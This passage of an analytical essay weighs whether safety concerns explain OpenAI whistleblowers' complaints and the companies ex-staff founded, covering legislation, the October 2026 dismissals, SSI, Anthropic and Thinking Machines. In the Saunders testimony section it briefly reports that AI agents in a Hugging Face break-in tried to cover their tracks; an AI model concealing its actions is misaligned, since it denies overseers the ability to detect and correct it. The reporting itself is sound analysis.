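The letter offers little evidence about OpenAI. It describes no incident, and Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the lack of detail. Kokotajlo told *The New York Times* more bluntly that OpenAI's people were "recklessly racing to be the first there", which is also a judgment rather than an observation. Confidentiality agreements may explain some of the vagueness. OpenAI's reply was just as general and repeated the assurances it had given about the departures. VentureBeat noted that the safety and security committee OpenAI had announced a week earlier included many of its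 own directors.

### What became of the four requests

OpenAI had already met most of the request about contracts before the letter appeared.

California has partly met the request for anonymous reporting. Its AI safety law of September 2025, SB 53, requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law also protects some staff who warn the authorities, but Sayidali and colleagues object that it does so only when the danger is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Late amendments also narrowed who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The law mainly covers employees whose job is to manage the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer who comes across a danger in other work may have no protection.

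Open criticism became more common at OpenAI. Only four of its current employees had signed the 2024 letter. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, including 394 from OpenAI, signed a petition to slow the development of the most advanced systems. The increase is large even considering that a petition with hundreds of signatures is much safer to join than a letter with thirteen.

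Protection against retaliation depends mostly on Congress. In May 2025 six senators, three from each party, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026 two of the sponsors, Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, this time covering contractors too. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the original bill could leave out evaluators whom companies hire to test their models.

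A draft House bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, would also protect whistleblowers. But it would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), so it might weaken California's rules. The law firm Steptoe (2026) listed no AI whistleblower law among those Congress had enacted by early August 2026.

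### Saunders's testimony to the Senate

Saunders and Toner testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 17 September 2024 (Hendrix, 2024). Saunders had first-hand knowledge of some of what he described. He had seen security weaknesses that would have let engineers steal GPT-4, and he said that the Superalignment team "had to figure it out as we went along". He also said that OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor" when testing models for dangerous abilities, but his written testimony gives no example. The security claim is the most valuable part of his testimony because it is specific enough for an investigator to check.

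Other parts of the testimony were not inside knowledge. Saunders told the senators that o1, a model OpenAI had announced a few days earlier, could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat. He was probably right, but he had left the company seven months before the announcement and was relying on what OpenAI had published.

Saunders also thought it plausible that someone could build AGI in as little as three years (by September 2027), and he warned that such systems might carry out cyberattacks on their own or hide their misbehaviour. This warning looks more credible after the Hugging Face break-in than it did in 2024. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the agents that OpenAI investigated that summer had also tried to cover their tracks. However, the harm was far from catastrophic, and the break-in does not show that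 OpenAI had neglected safety in the way he described.

Saunders asked Congress for a clear point of contact for insiders and legal protection for those who used it. He also wanted an independent oversight body and outside testing of models before and after release, with the results shared. He said the whole industry had incentives to put speed first, so better leaders at OpenAI would not have removed his main concern.

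### Complaints to regulators and the courts

On 1 July 2024 one or more OpenAI whistleblowers sent a separate complaint to Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, according to a letter from Senator Grassley to the company. *The Washington Post* reported the complaint two weeks later. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from taking concerns to regulators, partly by making them give up the commission's rewards for tips. OpenAI replied that its policies protected the right to make such disclosures. DailyAI's *Senate probes OpenAI’s safety and governance after whistleblower claims* (2024) reported that five senators asked the company that month about its safety practices and employee agreements.

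The complaint is about the wording of contracts and contains almost no predictions. A regulator can read the contracts, so the complaint's credibility depends little on the whistleblowers' motives. The complaint does not show that OpenAI's models were unsafe.

In 2025 former employees publicly opposed OpenAI's plan to free its business from the nonprofit's control. In April, twelve of them, including Kokotajlo, Saunders, Adler and Campbell, asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit. They could report from experience that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly told staff that the nonprofit's control was critical to the mission, and had used it to recruit them. Their claim that a company without that control would be tempted to cut corners on safety was a prediction. Later that month, former employees signed an open letter to California's attorney general that called the plan a "palpable threat" to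 the nonprofit's mission, according to Goldman's *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*.

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The company had been talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had legal power over the change, so the former employees deserve only part of the credit.

### The dismissals of October 2026

The 2024 contracts restricted what people could say after leaving OpenAI, but more recent disputes are about what current employees may say or share. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had objected to a product launch. The company said it fired her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

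Around the start of October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later the three described their dismissals to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies and the public in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. Balesni says he learned that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She says she had been given the access for recruiting and had asked IT staff to remove it, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes.

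OpenAI says all three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told NPR that they did so more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It denied that the firings "were about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News put it in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It has not disclosed the specific reasons, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

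Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers write that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time" during the investigation, and people whose job is to share information with outsiders can easily break a rule that is new or unclear. A similar dispute followed Aschenbrenner's firing in 2024. According to Zvi's *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner said he had removed the sensitive parts of a document before sharing it with outside researchers, but that is only his side.

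The three researchers criticised OpenAI in public within days of leaving. Anyone who had signed the old exit contract would have risked their equity by doing so. The researchers also wrote that, until they were dismissed, staff "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly". This is favourable evidence because they had little reason to flatter the company. They complained that colleagues no longer know what might get them fired, and asked OpenAI to set out how its employees may work with outside safety organisations. One of OpenAI's research leaders "strongly" agreed with their recommendations in a memo that the company gave to NPR.

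## How far safety explains each new company

The organisations that people built after leaving OpenAI offer another check on the reasons they gave. Five questions are worth asking about each one:

1. What reason did the founders give for starting it, and have they changed it since?
2. Did they press the same concern inside OpenAI first?
3. Do its legal form and its terms with investors bind it to that reason?
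4. What did it do when safety would have cost it money or time?
5. Would distrust, a wish for control or money explain the same facts equally well?

An organisation's later conduct is weak evidence of its founders' motives. A founder who feared unsafe AI may compromise on safety under competitive pressure five years later, and one who never cared about safety may keep a safety promise because customers like it. Terms that the founders wrote at the start are better evidence, provided they would lose something by breaking them.

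### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever announced Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI. His co-founders were Daniel Levy, another former OpenAI researcher, and Daniel Gross, an investor who had led AI work at Apple. SSI launched with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning a safe AI far more capable than people. It planned to skip the intermediate products that other laboratories sell, to keep its work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". If Leike was right that products had pushed safety aside at OpenAI, this was a sensible remedy, because SSI would have no intermediate launch dates to meet.

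The launch statement was much vaguer about what would hold SSI to the plan. In it, SSI promised to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, but did not explain how anyone would tell whether safety was ahead, or who could stop the work if it wasn't. Hetzner (2024) pointed out that SSI had not said how it would earn a return for investors, or whether it would cap their profits as OpenAI then did. The public has little except Sutskever's word for what SSI will do, which is the kind of assurance he thought was unreliable from Altman when he tried to remove him as OpenAI's chief executive.

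Ilya Sutskever co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, but his memos to the board were mostly about Altman's honesty. He said he left OpenAI to pursue an idea, though the stated purpose of the company he founded, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), is safety.

SSI's fundraising is poor evidence that investors were paying for safety. The company raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion. By February 2025 it was discussing a valuation of at least $20 billion, still without revenue, according to Reuters' *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI in talks to be valued at $20 billion*. That April it raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion. Even its investors had seen little of its research, The Decoder noted, citing the *Financial Times*. They were presumably betting on Sutskever's record, which includes some of the central discoveries of modern AI.

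In mid-2025 Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI and, when that failed, hired its chief executive, Gross, and his investment partner, according to CTech. In a message to staff and investors, published in SSI's *Updates* (2025), Sutskever wrote that Gross had left on 29 June and that he himself was now chief executive. He was "flattered" by the interest from buyers but wanted to see the work through. Refusing Meta is consistent with SSI's promise of independence, but equally with a wish for control, and Sutskever may have had less need to sell because he already had a fortune in OpenAI shares. Gross's exit suggests that he was not strongly committed to the mission, but he had never worked at OpenAI, so it doesn't help explain why people left that company.

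In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence, and he answered "Maybe." He still saw the appeal of avoiding the market's "rat race", but he thought superintelligence might take a long time and had come to think that people cannot prepare for powerful AI until they have seen it. He now put more weight on releasing AI gradually and in advance, and said that even the original plan would have ended in a gradual release. Patel added that engineers had made aeroplanes and the Linux operating system safer mostly by putting them into use and fixing what failed.

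This is a respectable safety argument, so the change is not necessarily a retreat. The argument is also close to the one OpenAI has long made for releasing its models, and the change would let SSI sell products. When Patel asked how the company would make money, Sutskever said the answer "will reveal itself".

SSI had still released nothing by late 2026. In July Nvidia invested, reportedly $5 billion, in a deal that will increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. NVIDIA (2026) wrote that it had obtained "rare access" to SSI's research before investing, and still called the company a "straight-shot" laboratory. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) found that SSI had produced no notable models or research papers. A month after the deal, SSI investor Gavin Baker said that a first model was days away, but no launch followed.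 Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) added, without giving a source, that some investors were pressing for progress towards a product. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) reports that SSI has raised about $8 billion in three rounds and that its last known valuation is still $32 billion. It gives an 8 per cent chance that SSI will release or announce anything of its own before 2027.

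SSI has therefore kept its promise for more than two years, but outsiders cannot tell how much it gave up to do so. If it had nothing ready to sell, it gave up little. Outsiders also cannot tell how much of the work concerns safety, because SSI publishes none of it, and Sutskever told Patel that circumstances kept him from discussing some of his ideas about how machines could learn. On the public record, ambition to pursue a new line of research explains SSI at least as well as fear of what OpenAI was doing.

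### Anthropic

Anthropic's founders have a much better claim to have tried to change OpenAI before leaving, since Amodei fought to preserve the merge-and-assist clause in 2019. Their public explanation for leaving has since shifted from research to trust, although their distrust was not new.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that constrains it only loosely and that OpenAI's business now shares. Its more unusual safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect four of its seven directors. The founders elect the other three and hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on other matters. Strategic partners, such as the big technology companies that have invested in Anthropic, hold non-voting shares.

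These terms look like a response to what went wrong at OpenAI. A partner without votes has less power than Microsoft gained in 2019, although it may have other kinds of influence. Microsoft now invests in Anthropic, which said in November 2025 that it would buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. The trustees could face the problem that defeated OpenAI's directors in 2023, since they can change the board but cannot make the staff stay. People who left OpenAI partly over who controlled it have kept a majority of votes for themselves. This protects the company from shareholders who want quicker profits, but it would also suit founders who just wanted to be in charge.

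Anthropic's early investors exerted little commercial pressure. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded research on the dangers of AI, led the $124 million round in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX later collapsed in a fraud, led a $580 million round the next year. Both belonged to communities that shared the founders' worries about AI. Much larger sums from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft came later, once the company had a product to sell.

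Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but delayed its release to do more safety testing and avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, the race began anyway, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. Anthropic probably lost an early lead with the public by waiting, and the delay is the best evidence that its founders' caution was sincere.

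The history of Anthropic's scaling policy suggests otherwise. In September 2023 the company promised to pause training or delay a release if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause on its own, arguing that nobody would be safer if it stopped while less careful competitors carried on. That argument may well be right, but it applied equally in 2023, and OpenAI could use it to defend almost any release. OpenAI's merge-and-assist clause and Anthropic's promise to pause were both meant for a time when stopping would be expensive, and both companies weakened their promises as that time came closer. In Anthropic's favour, it announced the change openly, whereas Amodei says he had to find Microsoft's veto in the contract himself.

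Anthropic's conduct since then has been mixed. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos, a model with strong abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and did not plan to release it to the public. Two months later it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards. It also refused a demand from the US Department of Defense to lift its contractual bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, barred military contractors from doing business with it, and had phased out its products by October.

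Few AI companies have given up so much for a principle. The principle concerns how governments use AI and has little to do with whether AI systems will do what people intend, though OpenAI's founders had also feared how a dictator might use AI. Anthropic did not object to military work in general, and US forces used Claude to identify and rank targets in Iran.

In November 2026 Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq in the largest public offering ever, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. It is hard to believe that a company of this size, with new shareholders to satisfy, is still (if it ever was) three-quarters "public good", as Amodei wanted in 2020. Hagey and Jin report that Amodei has compared OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies that knowingly sell a harmful product. Anthropic sells much the same kind of product, so the comparison works only if Anthropic's precautions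 make a large difference.

Safety explains a good deal about Anthropic's structure and some of its costlier decisions. It explains less about why the founders could not stay at OpenAI. Distrust and the wish to run their own laboratory seem to have been the decisive reasons. Commercial motives don't explain the early years well, because the founders left before anyone knew how much money language models would make, and then held back their first model.

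### Thinking Machines Lab

Murati resigned from OpenAI in September 2024 and said she wanted time and space for her own exploration. She did not complain about safety, although she had supplied material for Sutskever's memo. In February 2025 she launched Thinking Machines Lab, which set out to make AI easier to understand and to adapt to people's needs. It promised to prevent misuse of its models and to share its safety methods, as most laboratories do, but safety was one of several commitments.

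Two of the people who joined her make the company look more like a safety venture than it was. Lilian Weng had led safety work at OpenAI until November 2024. Schulman had led alignment work there, then moved to Anthropic in August 2024 to concentrate on alignment. He said that a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving. About half a year later he left Anthropic to become chief scientist at Thinking Machines. He probably would not have left Anthropic so soon if he had mainly wanted to work at the company most committed to safety. A new laboratory could offer both of them more say over what it built and a founder's share of the rewards.

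Thinking Machines is also a public benefit corporation, but this status imposes few obligations, and Murati can reportedly outvote the other directors combined. In July 2025 investors put in $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation, before the company had released a product. NVIDIA later made what it called a significant investment and agreed to supply at least a gigawatt of computing systems, a scale usually associated with the largest laboratories. The announcement described the purpose as "customizable AI at scale".

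Andrew Tulloch, a founder of Thinking Machines, left for Meta in October 2025. Two other founders, Luke Metz and chief technology officer Barret Zoph, returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Zoph had resigned from OpenAI on the same day as Murati, and people who leave a company because they think it is dangerous do not usually return within a year and a half. The founders seem to have started Thinking Machines because they saw a commercial opportunity and wanted independence, as they more or less said.

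### The nonprofits and a hedge fund

Nonprofits have no shares to sell, so money is a much less likely motive for founding one. Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, left in 2021 to study more theoretical questions and founded the Alignment Research Center. The center also developed tests for dangerous abilities in AI models, and the team behind them became METR in 2023. OpenAI later asked METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Christiano's career fits very well with a concern for safety. It is weaker evidence that he objected to how OpenAI handled safety, because he could have left only to do research that was easier elsewhere.

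He has since helped oversee both companies. He was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and in September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, with a seat as a non-voting observer on the board of its business. A safety researcher with his views would be unlikely to take the post if he thought OpenAI could not be corrected. OpenAI also gains credibility from having him, and the appointment will mean more if he can persuade the other directors to stop something.

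Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts how AI may develop. Its best-known work, *AI 2027*, describes how a race between laboratories could end in catastrophe. He had already risked his equity so that he could remain free to criticise OpenAI, and through the project he continues the argument he made when he left. Of the ventures discussed here, his most closely matches its founder's stated reason for leaving. Brundage launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute in January 2026 to promote independent audits of leading AI companies. That fits the reasons he gave for leaving, which did not include a complaint about OpenAI's safety record.

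Aschenbrenner had also raised a concern inside OpenAI, writing to the board that the company's security was too weak to keep out foreign spies. He says OpenAI told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal, which OpenAI denies. He then published *Situational Awareness*, an essay arguing that AI would soon automate its own research, and started an investment fund of the same name, with Gross among its backers. The fund invested in companies that stood to gain from the growth of AI. It managed about $45 billion at its peak in July 2026, then lost $35 billion the same month.

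The fund does not prove that his warnings were insincere, since a person can believe that AI is dangerous and still invest in it. But the fund was a bet that his forecast would come true, and it could make money without making AI safer. It mainly shows that his forecasts had commercial value, whereas his security memo is evidence about OpenAI.

### Founders who gave no safety reason

Many people left OpenAI to start companies without any public dispute. Pieter Abbeel and two colleagues left in 2017 to found Covariant, which makes software for warehouse robots. David Luan, a former vice president, co-founded Adept to build AI that operates office software. Aravind Srinivas co-founded the search company Perplexity, and Liam Fedus, who had led much of the work of refining OpenAI's models, co-founded Periodic Labs to automate scientific experiments. To start these companies, they needed only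 skills that investors wanted and an idea OpenAI was not pursuing.

The table lists twelve of the better-known companies that former OpenAI staff founded or co-founded between 2017 and 2025, and shows whether the founders presented safety as each company's main purpose.

| Company | Launched | Main aim | Safety as main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariant | 2017 | Warehouse robots | No |
| Cresta | 2017 | AI for call centres | No |
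| Daedalus | 2019 | Automated factories | No |
| Living Carbon | 2019 | Trees that absorb more carbon | No |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Safe, general-purpose AI | Yes |
| Adept | 2022 | AI that operates software | No |
| Perplexity | 2022 | AI search | No |
| SSI | 2024 | Safe superintelligence | Yes |
| Eureka Labs | 2024 | Education | No |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 2025 | Adaptable AI | No |
| Periodic Labs | 2025 | Automated science | No |
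| Applied Compute | 2025 | AI agents for businesses | No |

Two of the twelve companies claimed a safety purpose. The true share is probably lower, since lists like this miss small start-ups, most of which have ordinary commercial aims. The count leaves out Musk's xAI because he had been a director and donor at OpenAI, not an employee. Adding the three nonprofits would raise the share to five in fifteen. Counting only founders who have named OpenAI's neglect of safety as their main reason for leaving would lower the share sharply, since Sutskever has never said so and Amodei says disagreements about safety were not enough reason to leave.

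Anthropic and SSI are also unusual in competing with OpenAI to build AGI, whereas Cresta or Perplexity could do well whichever laboratory built it first. Founders who enter that race after warning about its dangers need to explain why another competitor will help, and a promise to be safer is the obvious explanation, whether or not safety was their motive. Anthropic is also worth more than the other eleven companies combined, so anyone who judges the departures by the most successful company will greatly overestimate how common disputes over safety were.
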